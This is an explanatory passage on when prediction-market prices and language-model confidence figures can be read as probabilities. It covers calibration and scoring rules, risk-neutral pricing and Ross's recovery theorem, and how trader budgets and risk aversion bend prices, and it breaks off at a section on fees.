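# When market prices and language model outputs should not be read as probabilities

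## Prices, model outputs and what calibration means

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to a future event, such as an election or a temperature record. People now also ask for forecasts from language models, which are programs trained to continue text. Both produce numbers that look like probabilities. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at 70 cents, and a language model asked about the same event answers "70%". The natural reading of either number is that events like this one happen seven times in ten.

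A market price can be read as a probability only if traders collectively have a fair idea of how often such events happen and the price matches that idea, without adjustment for risk, fees or the wait for the payout. A language model's figure can be read this way only if training has tied it to how often the model's forecasts come true. Neither trading nor learning to predict text guarantees these conditions, so whether a given 70 means seven in ten has to be checked.

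### The contract and the model

The contract in the example is a binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Trading on prediction markets registered in the United States passed $25 billion in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a rule proposed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

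Traders, not the exchange, set the price by posting offers. Offers that nobody has accepted yet are listed in an order book. The bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell, and the spread is the gap between them. *The Orderbook*, a help page from the US-regulated exchange Kalshi, shows a contract with a bid of 71 cents and an ask of 74 cents for Yes, and a bid of 26 cents and an ask of 29 cents for No. The two sides mirror each other because a Yes and a No together always pay $1, so an offer to buy Yes at 71 cents is equivalent to an offer to sell No at 29 cents.

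The number a market displays as its price is a matter of convention. Polymarket, an exchange that settles its trades on a blockchain, displays the midpoint of the bid and the ask. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, users see 37 cents, or "37%", though a buyer would pay 40 and a seller would get 34. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old. Polymarket explains this under the heading "Prices Are Probabilities", but even a reader who accepts that heading could choose any probability from 34% to 40% in this example.

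A language model also produces two numbers that could be read as probabilities. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text, given the text before it. The model computes one at every step, whether or not the text concerns forecasting. Verbalized confidence is the probability the model states, in words or figures, when someone asks how sure it is. This statement is itself generated text, and it is usually the only one of the two that a user sees. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be trustworthy while its verbalized confidence is not, or the reverse.

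### Belief, frequency and price

Some of the confusion comes from the word "probability", which can refer to a person's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic definition, in which your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Because this definition equates belief with price, it makes market prices look easier to interpret as probabilities than they are. The careful version of the definition has the bet pay in utility, meaning what the money is worth to the bettor, but real contracts pay in dollars. A dollar is worth more to a poor bettor than to a rich one, so they may name different prices even if they hold the same belief. People may also buy at one price and sell only at another, or bet to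 mislead others.

A long-run frequency is the share of cases in which something happens, as the number of cases grows. It does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it does depend on which cases one counts. A single election belongs to many groups at once (all elections, all elections for that office, all elections with an incumbent running), and each group has its own frequency.

A market price is a number at which people will trade, and it combines the views of many people with different beliefs and different amounts of money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, write that the price of a binary contract gives the market's expectation of the probability "assuming risk neutrality", that is, if traders care only about how many dollars they will get on average. A footnote adds that price and probability can differ when the event is related to how much traders value extra money.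 The paper still calls the number implied by the price a "probability". It acknowledges this shortcut, and also that it speaks of "the market" as if it were a person with expectations.

Exchanges argue that prices can be read as probabilities. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives the example of a question with a 40% chance of a Yes, where the Yes contract is worth 40 cents on average. If many people thought the true chance was higher, they could buy at a profit, and their buying would push the price up, so prices should reflect the true probabilities. This is a good argument that prices move toward what traders believe, but it doesn't show that prices fully reach those beliefs, since buyers may run out of money, pay a fee or dislike the risk. It also doesn't show that traders' beliefs match how often the event happens. The CFTC claims only that prices "offer informational value as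 to the probability" of the event, which would be true even if prices were always ten points too high.

### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated if, among forecasts of x%, the event happens x% of the time. This definition applies to a collection of forecasts and has no meaning for a single one. In the summer of 2003, an offshore exchange listed a contract on whether the Pentagon official John Poindexter would be out of his job by the end of August. According to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, early trading put the chance at 40%, the price jumped to around 80 on reports that he would resign, fell back toward 50, and closed at 96 on the day he issued a resignation letter. His resignation alone can't show whether 40% was too low, and to find out we would need the outcomes of a few hundred contracts that all traded at 40.

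Whether prices are calibrated depends on which contracts are grouped together. Suppose half of all 70-cent contracts concern politics and pay out 80% of the time, while the other half concern the weather and pay out 60% of the time. As a group, the 70-cent contracts are perfectly calibrated, but the price is ten points too low for the political contracts and ten points too high for the weather contracts.

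Discrimination is how well a score ranks events that happen above those that don't, regardless of the score's scale. For a language model answering questions, the "event" is often that its answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the standard example of calibration without discrimination: a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is accurate but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The table compares such a forecaster with two others on the same 100 events, 70 of which happen.

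| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happens | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% for all 100 events | 70 of the 100 happen | Yes | No |
| Timid | 52% for 70 events, 48% for 30 | All of the 70 happen, none of the 30 | No | Perfectly |
| Informed | 85% for 80 events, 10% for 20 | 68 of the 80 happen, 2 of the 20 | Yes | Fairly well |

The timid forecaster's forecasts all stay close to 50%, but a reader who learned how they correspond to outcomes could use them to predict every event correctly. The flat forecaster is calibrated but nearly useless. Adjusting its numbers won't help, because it gives every event the same one.

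### Scoring forecasts

Researchers most often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts. If 40 out of 100 forecasts average 70% but only 60% of those events happen, and the other 60 forecasts have no gap, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The flat forecaster has an ECE of zero and the timid one an ECE of 0.48. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), a paper on eliciting confidence from language models, points out that ECE has the weakness of not measuring discrimination. The result also depends on the choice of bins, and some researchers now use versions without bins, such as the one in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026).

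AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often someone would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting as half a win. If three events that happened had forecasts of 90%, 80% and 60%, and one that did not happen had 70%, the event that happened has the higher forecast in two of the three possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The flat forecaster gets 0.5, the same as random ranking, the informed one 0.79 and the timid one a perfect 1.

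Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) judges confidence signals by AUROC because the numbers models state are often badly scaled even where the ranking is sound. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in practice, since a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep its score. Ranking seems to matter more to a user who can rescale the numbers using a record of past outcomes, and calibration to one who has to act on the raw numbers.

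Two further scores measure both properties together, and lower is better on each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. On questions where half the answers are yes, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, a common benchmark. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecast of 99% for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, where the maximum is 1, and a log score of 4.6, where there is no maximum.

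Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

Because the Brier score mixes the two properties, a forecaster with perfect ranking can still come last. In the table, the informed forecaster scores 0.12, the flat one 0.21 and the timid one, whose ranking is perfect, 0.23. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared six categories of contract on Kalshi and found that political prices had by far the worst ECE, 0.117, but the best Brier score, 0.119. Cryptocurrency prices had an ECE of 0.007 and a Brier score of 0.174. The political prices were off in scale, but they separated the events that happened from the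 rest much more sharply.

All four scores require only a list of forecasts and a list of outcomes, which exchanges produce routinely. AI developers could produce them for most of their tests but generally don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any. OpenAI's report on the older GPT-4 did include calibration figures.

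### Log odds, the intercept and the slope

Most corrections are simplest in log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0.85 for 70%, zero for 50% and −0.85 for 30%. Adding a fixed amount to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For example, adding log 1.5, about 0.41, raises 50% to 60% but 98% only to 98.7%, and no number of such additions can raise a forecast above 100%.

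On this scale a straight line describes many of the ways in which quoted numbers go wrong:

log odds of the true frequency = a + b × log odds of the quoted number

Here a is the recalibration intercept and b the recalibration slope. For calibrated forecasts, a is 0 and b is 1.

A slope above 1 means that the quoted numbers are too close to 50%. Le gives the example of a contract at 70 cents with a slope of 1.83, which was estimated from political contracts about a week before they resolved. With the intercept at zero, the contract's log odds of 0.85 become 1.83 × 0.85 = 1.55, or about 83%. A slope below 1 means that the quoted numbers are too extreme; a slope of 0.5 would bring 70% back to about 60%. The timid forecaster needs a very large slope, since multiplying its log odds by 50 would turn its 52% and 48% into 98% and 2%. Any positive slope preserves the order of the forecasts and therefore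 the AUROC.

The intercept, a, pushes every forecast in the same direction. If an extra dollar is worth one and a half times as much to investors when the event doesn't happen as when it does, then a is log 1.5 and b is 1. A quoted 20% has odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

| Quoted number | True frequency with slope 1.83, intercept 0 | True frequency with slope 1, intercept log 1.5 |
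|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 83% | 78% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |

The two distortions look much alike at 70% and 90%, so someone who saw only favorites could easily confuse them, but at 20% they point in opposite directions. If the intercept was wrong but a trader had learned from favorites to stretch prices by 1.83, the trader would read a 20-cent contract as a 7% chance instead of the correct 27%. The later sections therefore sort each distortion by whether it acts on the intercept or the slope.

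A slope other than 1 and a nonzero intercept can also occur together, and then neither is easy to interpret alone. With a slope of 1.83 and an intercept of log 1.5, the quote that needs no correction is about 38% instead of 50%. Quotes between 38% and 50% should then move up, some of them past 50%, although the slope alone would push them down. Le therefore treats a slope above 1 as a sign that prices are squeezed toward 50% only when the intercept is close to zero, and keeps both numbers in the correction formula.

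## Risk-neutral pricing and the value of money in each outcome

A price can differ from the chance of an event even when every trader knows that chance exactly. Suppose all traders agree that the chance of a recession next year is 20%. A contract that pays $1 if there is a recession may still trade at 27 cents, because people lose jobs and savings in recessions, and an extra dollar is worth more to them then. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though premiums exceed the average payout per policy. Economists call the 20% the physical probability, the probability that the event will happen. The 27% is the risk-neutral probability, which is the probability that traders who didn't care about risk would have to believe to pay the same price.

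### From probability to price

Suppose a claim pays $1 in one outcome and nothing in any other. Let p be the probability of that outcome and m the value of an extra dollar in it, relative to a dollar today. An investor gains by buying more of the claim when its price is below p × m and by selling when its price is above p × m, so the price settles at p × m. The values of m across all outcomes make up the pricing kernel.

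Someone who buys one such claim for every outcome will receive a dollar whatever happens. The prices therefore add up to the price of a sure dollar, which is a little less than $1 when interest rates are positive. Dividing each price by this total gives numbers that sum to one:

risk-neutral probability of outcome i = p_i × m_i / (p_1 × m_1 + p_2 × m_2 + …)

Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, stress that these numbers are rescaled prices and need not match how often the outcomes occur. (A formula of the same form, with rewards in place of the value of money, describes one way of training language models.) In the recession example, let a dollar be worth 1.5 times as much in a recession as otherwise:

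| Outcome | Physical probability | Value of a dollar | Product | Risk-neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 20% | 1.5 | 0.30 | 27.3% |
| No recession | 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 72.7% |

To recover the original probabilities, we divide each risk-neutral probability by the value of a dollar in that outcome and rescale so they add up to 1. For the recession, 0.273/1.5 is 0.182. The other outcome stays at 0.727, so the total is 0.909, and 0.182/0.909 gives 20% again. Converting in either direction is easy if you know the value of a dollar in a recession, which is 1.5 here.

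Before interest, buyers of the recession contract pay 27.3 cents for an average payout of 20 cents, so on average they lose about a quarter of their money. The sellers earn the difference for agreeing to pay out in a year when they may be short of money themselves. This difference is a risk premium, and it can persist for decades even if nobody misjudges the odds.

### A shift in log odds, different for each event

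For a binary contract the formula becomes simpler in odds, because the total cancels:

risk-neutral odds = physical odds × (value of a dollar if the event happens / value of a dollar if it doesn't)

The log odds implied by the recession contract's price are therefore log 1.5, or 0.41, higher than those of the physical probability. Recalibrating the price to correct this requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.41. For an event that is good for investors, the intercept is positive, because a dollar is worth more if the event doesn't happen. If an event can happen in several ways, such as a mild or deep recession, the formula uses the average value of a dollar across them, weighted by how likely each is.

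Each event has its own ratio, so the shift is hard to estimate from past outcomes. Suppose someone collects many recession contracts with a 20% chance, priced at 27.3 cents, and as many contracts on avoiding a recession, priced at 72.7 cents. Correcting the first group requires an intercept of −0.41, and correcting the second requires one of +0.41. A single line fitted to both groups has an intercept of zero and a slope of 1.41, so the prices look too close to 50%, although each group is only shifted. Applying that slope to a football match priced at 70 cents would give 77%, even though that price probably needed no adjustment for risk.

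### Whole distributions from option prices

Stock options give far more detail than a single binary contract. A call option on a stock index pays the amount by which the index ends above a set level, the strike, and nothing if it ends below. If calls with strikes of 99, 100 and 101 cost $5.20, $4.65 and $4.14, then buying one call at 99 and one at 101 and selling two at 100 costs 5.20 + 4.14 − 9.30 = $0.04. Together they pay $1 if the index ends at 100, less if it ends slightly to either side, and nothing outside the range from 99 to 101. Four cents is therefore roughly the price of a dollar paid when the index ends near 100, and repeating the calculation at every strike gives the price of a dollar at every level.

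Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that, in general, the second derivative of the option price with respect to the strike is the price of a dollar paid only if the asset finishes at that strike. Dividing these prices by the price of a dollar paid in every outcome gives a complete risk-neutral distribution.

Event contracts allow the same thing with less arithmetic. Kalshi lists contracts on whether monthly inflation will exceed thresholds such as 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%. If the first trades at 60 cents and the second at 35, a dollar paid only if inflation is above 0.2% but not above 0.3% costs 25 cents. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) builds 282 such distributions ahead of 46 releases of the US consumer price index. Their means had a root mean squared error of 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for repeating the previous month's figure. The paper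 treats the distributions as beliefs, with a caveat about fees and attitudes to risk. That seems reasonable for a single month's inflation, since a tenth of a point changes hardly anyone's wealth.

It is not reasonable to read the price of a dollar paid in a stock market crash as the probability of the crash. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, extracted prices from options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for April 27, 2011. A dollar paid if the index fell by more than about a third within six months cost 2.3 cents. Ross also made up 5,000 artificial half-years by drawing months at random from the index's returns between 1960 and 2010, and only four of them (0.08%) contained a fall of more than 32%. Investors may have thought a crash was far more likely than this historical rate, or they may have been willing to pay a great deal for money in a crash, and the option prices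 are consistent with either explanation.

### Why prices alone cannot separate belief from taste

The price depends only on the product of p and m. A risk-neutral probability of 27.3% is consistent with a belief of 20% and a value ratio of 1.5, a belief of 27.3% and a ratio of 1, or a belief of 33.3% and a ratio of 0.75. Prices for more outcomes don't help, because each new outcome adds its own unknown value of a dollar. *Misspecified Recovery* (Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman, 2014) gives the general result that every price stays the same if the probabilities are multiplied by any positive factors that leave them summing to one and the kernel is divided by the same factors. Inferring a physical probability from a price therefore requires information or an assumption that prices don't provide.

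One way to estimate the value of money in each outcome is to use a utility function, which describes how the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. A common choice makes that value proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ, where γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 3, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a recession when consumption is 12.6% lower there. If γ is 10, consumption needs to be only 4% lower. The method is simple, but the result depends heavily on γ, and Ross notes that published estimates of it range from two or three to 500.

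Another approach estimates the physical distribution from past returns and divides the option-implied prices by it to get the kernel. This assumes that investors expect the future to resemble the past, and it is weakest for rare events, which are of most interest. For the 2011 crash figures, it gives 0.023/0.0008, so a dollar after the crash would be worth about 29 times as much as a dollar today. It seems more likely that investors put the chance of a crash above 0.08% than that they were so frightened, since the 0.08% comes from fifty years of one country's returns, which contain very few crashes. The problem is usually worse for event contracts, because many concern things that have happened only a few times or never.

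### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross proposed a method that uses the prices claims would have in every state the economy could be in, including the present one. Nobody can observe all of these prices, so Ross estimated them from options with different expiry dates. The method does not use past returns or assume a particular utility function.

An economy with two states shows how the method works. In a good year, a dollar paid next year costs 72 cents if it depends on another good year and 27 cents if it depends on a recession. In a recession year, the same two claims cost 30 and 45 cents. Ross assumes that the value of a dollar depends only on the state the economy is in, not on how it got there, apart from a constant discount for each year of waiting. Let x be the value of a dollar in a recession relative to a dollar in a good year. Removing x from the prices leaves 0.72 and 0.27/x in a good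 year, and 0.30x and 0.45 in a recession year. Each pair now consists of physical probabilities times the yearly discount. Probabilities sum to one, so both pairs must have the same total:

0.72 + 0.27/x = 0.30x + 0.45

The only positive solution is x = 1.5, which makes both totals 0.90. The physical probability of going from a good year into a recession is then (0.27/1.5)/0.90, or 20%. With more states, the same condition becomes an eigenvector problem, which has exactly one positive solution by a standard theorem on positive matrices.

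The method derives x from interest rates. A guaranteed dollar next year costs 99 cents in a good year but only 75 cents in a recession, when people badly want money now. If it cost the same in both states, x = 1 would solve the equation and the recovered probability would be the risk-neutral one. Ross proves this for any number of states. He admits that the result "may seem strange", since people in an economy with steady interest rates could surely still dislike risk.

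Borovička and colleagues object to the assumption that only the current state matters, which fails if recessions do permanent damage. Suppose that each recession year leaves people poorer for good, so that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much from then on, and that the chance of a recession is 20% every year. Whether the current year is good or a recession, the claim that pays in a good year then costs 72 cents and the claim that pays in a recession costs 27 cents. The equation gives x = 1, so the method includes the whole risk premium in the physical probability and returns 27.3% instead of the correct 20%.

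The assumption can also fail without permanent damage if investors care about news of the distant future as well as what they can consume now. Economists model this with recursive preferences. Ross writes in a footnote that such preferences satisfy the assumption, but Borovička and colleagues work through a case that violates it. In a widely used model of the economy with a γ of 10, they find that the recovered distribution is very close to the risk-neutral one and far from the physical one. They present this result to show that the error could be large, and leave its actual size to be determined by statistical evidence.

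The limited evidence goes against the method. For the 2011 crash, Ross recovered a probability of 1.2%, about half the risk-neutral figure and fifteen times the historical one, but he called the exercise a first pass. Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, compared recovered distributions with later values of the S&P 500 and rejected the hypothesis that the values came from those distributions. The estimated prices also implied interest rates that were often negative or as high as several hundred percent, which is especially damaging because the method relies on interest rates.

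### The case for acting on risk-neutral probabilities

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis have argued that public officials should use risk-neutral probabilities without correcting them. *Optimal Outlooks* (Kocherlakota, 2012), a speech by the bank's then president, gives the example of a supervisor deciding whether large banks may pay dividends. Banks will not have the money they pay out today if financial markets later come under strain, when a loss does more harm than the same loss in a boom.

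The choice of probability can reverse the decision. In an invented example, the dividend brings a net benefit of $1 billion if there is no recession and a net loss of $3 billion if there is one. With the physical probabilities of 80% and 20%, the expected result is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, a gain of $0.2 billion, and the supervisor should allow the dividend. With the risk-neutral probabilities, the result is 0.727 × 1 − 0.273 × 3, a loss of about $0.09 billion, and the supervisor should refuse it. Households would also refuse it, because they value each dollar lost in a recession at one and a half times a dollar gained otherwise.

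Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2016) prove a general version in *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers*. An official who wants to make households as well off as possible should expand a policy until its extra benefits sum to zero across outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability and by the value of a dollar in that outcome. Those weights are proportional to the risk-neutral probabilities, so the official can take them from market prices without knowing what households believe or how much they dislike risk. A central bank with an inflation target should therefore set policy so that the risk-neutral expectation of inflation equals the target. If households fear high inflation more than low inflation, the bank would aim for a statistical average somewhat below the target.

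Economists, including Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford (1997), have complained that risk premiums contaminate market-based measures of expected inflation. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues reply that the premiums are what make the prices useful, because they measure how much households mind each outcome. Critics also point out that market prices forecast worse than statistical models. In *Market-Based Probabilities* (2015), Feldman and colleagues respond that the usual measures of forecast error give no extra weight to outcomes that hurt more.

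The argument depends on several conditions. Traded assets must cover every outcome that matters for the decision (economists call this complete markets), or at least the policy's benefits and losses. The official must count those benefits and losses in plain dollars or units of consumption, without giving recession losses extra weight, because risk-neutral probabilities already include that weight. The people whose trades set the prices must also value money in each outcome as the public does. The 2015 paper concedes that few households trade options, that thin trading can distort the prices, and that the bank has to extrapolate the probabilities of extreme outcomes, which are often the ones officials care about most.

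An official who uses risk-neutral probabilities adopts the public's beliefs along with its tastes, which is a further weakness. If good flood records show a 5% risk but households believe it is 20%, the risk-neutral probability includes their mistake. Feldman and colleagues accept this because, they argue, officials act on behalf of households and no single assessment is the "true" one. This position is easier to defend where experts disagree than where the records are good. Their argument also concerns decisions, so someone who wants to know how often recessions follow a price of 27 cents still has to remove the risk premium.

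### Whether survey answers are risk-weighted too

The economist John Cochrane has suggested that asking people what they believe may not avoid the problem of the kernel. If people need risk-neutral probabilities for their decisions, they may report those when surveyed about their expectations.

Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021), in *Do survey expectations of stock returns reflect risk adjustments?*, devised a test of whether survey respondents report risk-neutral expectations. Under risk-neutral probabilities, every traded asset has the same expected return as a safe one, because the extra weight on bad outcomes exactly offsets the risk premium. Respondents who report risk-neutral expectations should therefore forecast that stocks will return no more than government bonds. This holds even if their beliefs are mistaken, or if they differ in their beliefs or attitudes to risk, provided they can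 trade freely.

The researchers compared expected stock returns in several US surveys with Treasury yields over matching periods. Chief financial officers expected stocks to beat Treasuries by 3.9 percentage points on average over the next year, and in the longest series of individual investors the gap was 5.8 points. The average expected return was significantly above the Treasury yield in 27 of 28 series. The result also held for wealthy investors, who can usually borrow, and when the researchers used mortgage rates instead of Treasury yields.

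A milder version of the suggestion is that people give bad outcomes extra weight in their answers, but not enough to bring the answers down to the safe rate. To test this, Adam and colleagues compared the answers with the returns stocks later earned and with those a long-run statistical model predicted. On average, the answers were about right or, if anything, optimistic. They were too high in booms and too low after crashes, a pattern that aversion to risk would not produce.

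Surveys about stock returns thus seem to measure beliefs unweighted by the pricing kernel, though those beliefs contain errors. The result may not extend to more frightening subjects, because Adam and colleagues mention earlier cases in which people appeared to overestimate their chances of dying or of becoming victims of crime.

### Hedgers, worthless dollars and ordinary event contracts

Stock prices and option prices constrain one another because a trader can offset a position in options by trading the shares. Event contracts have no comparable underlying asset to trade. *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) treats their prices as risk-neutral probabilities but points out that no trading strategy can reproduce the payoff of a binary contract before the event is settled. The risk premium therefore depends on who trades the contract and what else they stand to gain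 or lose.

Suppose a fruit grower believes that the chance of a late frost is 10%, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to the grower after losing the crop. The grower would then pay up to 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a frost. People who grow no fruit value a dollar equally in both outcomes and will sell the contract for anything above 10 cents, so if enough of them take part, the price will return to about 10 cents. But a recession makes almost everyone poorer, so few people can sell insurance against it without charging extra for the risk. Hedging demand should therefore distort prices most when the event hurts nearly everyone, or when few outsiders trade the contract.

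The price instead understates the probability when the event makes dollars less valuable. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out pays when a dollar is worth nothing, so nobody should pay anything to hold it, however likely they think extinction is. The shift in log odds is then minus infinity, and the probability can't be recovered from the price, because the price would be zero at any probability below 1.

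Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose an upheaval has a 50% chance of happening, and half the time it would leave dollars worthless before the contract pays out. The average value of a dollar if the upheaval happens is half its normal value, so the risk-neutral probability is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50), or 33%. A reader who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance of the upheaval by 17 percentage points. Contracts on very high inflation have the same defect, because they pay in the currency that has lost its value.

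Most event contracts concern outcomes that make almost no difference to the value of a dollar for people in general, such as whether a city breaks a temperature record or a team wins a match. Chen and Kay give the standard result that an asset's risk premium depends on how its return moves with the pricing kernel. If the two are unrelated, the premium is zero, however uncertain the payoff. The risk premium on most event contracts should therefore be close to zero, at least for traders who stake a small part of their wealth on them. The table shows the physical probability that corresponds to a 50-cent price for events that lower traders' consumption by different amounts, using the utility function described above.

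| Consumption if the event happens | Physical probability, γ = 3 | Physical probability, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 50% |
| 1% lower | 49% | 47% |
| 5% lower | 46% | 37% |
| 20% lower | 34% | 10% |

The correction is smaller than many bid-ask spreads for an event that reduces people's consumption by 1%. It is large for financial crises, wars and other disasters, where the uncertainty about γ also matters most.

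Le's slope of 1.83 for political contracts turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%. For the value of money alone to explain that gap, a dollar would have to be worth twice as much to traders if the favored outcome fails as if it happens. With γ at 3, their consumption would have to be about 21% lower if it fails. Few elections put anything close to that much consumption at risk, so most of the miscalibration must have another cause.

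## Limited budgets, fees and locked-up capital

A price can differ from the probability even if the event has no effect on what a dollar is worth. Traders disagree about the odds, and the price depends on how much money each of them bets. They also pay fees and may wait months or years for a payout while their money earns nothing. Limited budgets and long waits tend to push prices toward 50 cents, so they might explain the political miscalibration that risk premiums can't.

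### Traders who bet everything they have

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the price when traders hold different beliefs, are indifferent to risk and have fixed budgets. Traders who put the probability of Yes above the price spend their whole budget on Yes, because they expect to profit on every dollar, while those who put it below the price spend their whole budget on No.

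Suppose each trader spends $1 on Yes if they think the chance is above the price p, and on No otherwise. If a share s of traders buys Yes, they get s/p contracts per trader in the market, and the buyers of No get (1−s)/(1−p). Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so these two amounts must be equal, which happens only when s = p. The price therefore equals the share of traders whose belief is above the price. At 33 cents, a third of the traders think the chance is above 33%, and the price is the same whether they think it is 35% or 95%.

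Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, averaging 80%. At a price of 80 cents, half the traders would buy Yes and half would buy No. But a No contract would cost only 20 cents, so the No buyers could afford four times as many contracts as the Yes buyers. The price has to fall until demand for the two contracts is equal, which happens when the share of traders buying Yes equals the price, p. That share is (1−p)/0.4, so p is 1/1.4, or about 71 cents. If beliefs instead ran from 0% to 40%, averaging 20%, the price would be about 29 cents.

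If the average belief is right in both cases, the prices are too close to 50 cents, and correcting them requires a slope of about 1.5 and an intercept of zero. Manski notes that Mukhtar Ali derived the same equation for horse-race bets in 1977, as a possible explanation of why favorites win more often than their odds imply and longshots less often.

With other patterns of belief, the gap can be larger or go the other way. For a given price p, the average belief is highest when the traders who buy Yes, a share p of the total, all put its probability at 100% and everyone else is just below p. The average is then p × 1 + (1−p) × p, or 2p − p². It is lowest when the buyers are just above p and everyone else is at 0%, which gives p². A price of 50 cents is therefore consistent with an average belief between 25% and 75%, and a price of 90 cents with one between 81% and 99%.

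Manski shows that if traders revise their beliefs after seeing the price, the price stays the same as long as each trader moves only part of the way toward it, because nobody then switches sides. Unequal budgets matter more, because if optimists have more money than pessimists, the price is the share of dollars, not of people, on the optimistic side.

### Traders who hold some money back

Few people stake everything they own on a small disagreement with the market. Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2004) and Wolfers and Zitzewitz's *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) responded to an early version of Manski's paper by modeling traders as risk-averse. Their main case is logarithmic utility (risk aversion γ = 1), in which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth.

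A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys this many Yes contracts:

number of contracts = y × (q − p) / (p × (1−p))

A negative number means the trader buys No contracts. A trader with $1,000 who believes 80% when the price is 70 cents buys 1,000 × 0.10/0.21, or 476 contracts, for $333. One of Manski's traders would spend the full $1,000. Since Yes and No contracts come in pairs, all traders' numbers must add up to zero, so the sum of y × (q − p) must too. The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth. With equal wealth and beliefs spread evenly from 60% to 100%, the price is 80 cents, compared with 71 cents for Manski's traders.

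Weighting beliefs by wealth can move the price far from the average belief. If nine traders with $100 each put an event's probability at 40% and one with $900 puts it at 80%, the average belief is 44% but the price is 60 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that this weighting could improve forecasts, since people with a record of good judgment may have become richer. That is plausible if traders made their money by forecasting, but less so if they brought it from elsewhere.

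When γ isn't 1, the price no longer exactly matches the average belief. Gjerstad proves that if beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average, traders with a γ between 0.5 and 1 produce prices closer to 50 cents than the average belief, as Manski's risk-neutral traders do, while traders with a γ above 1 produce prices further from 50 cents. For values between 0.5 and 1.5, which Gjerstad calls typical, the gap is small if most beliefs cluster around a single peak. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the gap is usually within one percentage point when beliefs span 10 points, and they describe Manski's example as the worst case.

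*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) shows that when all traders have the same wealth, only logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average belief for every possible pattern of beliefs. If wealth and beliefs are related, no utility function does. Outside stakes also make the price differ from the average belief, as when fruit growers use the market to insure against frost.

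The evidence on actual traders favors the milder models. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared prices on a real-money exchange with 1.4 million forecasts from a free contest in which players estimated each American football team's chance of winning. The prices were close to the average forecast. Where the two differed, prices were further from 50 cents, whereas Manski's model predicts they would be closer. But the contestants were not the traders, and the researchers dropped about 40% of the contestants for reporting 0% or 100% too often. The comparison is therefore better evidence that prices roughly follow opinion than evidence of how much risk traders accept.

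Burgi, Deng and Whelan find that modest disagreement among traders, combined with a small tendency to overstate small probabilities, is enough to reproduce the favorite–longshot pattern in Kalshi's prices.

### Fees change returns more than prices

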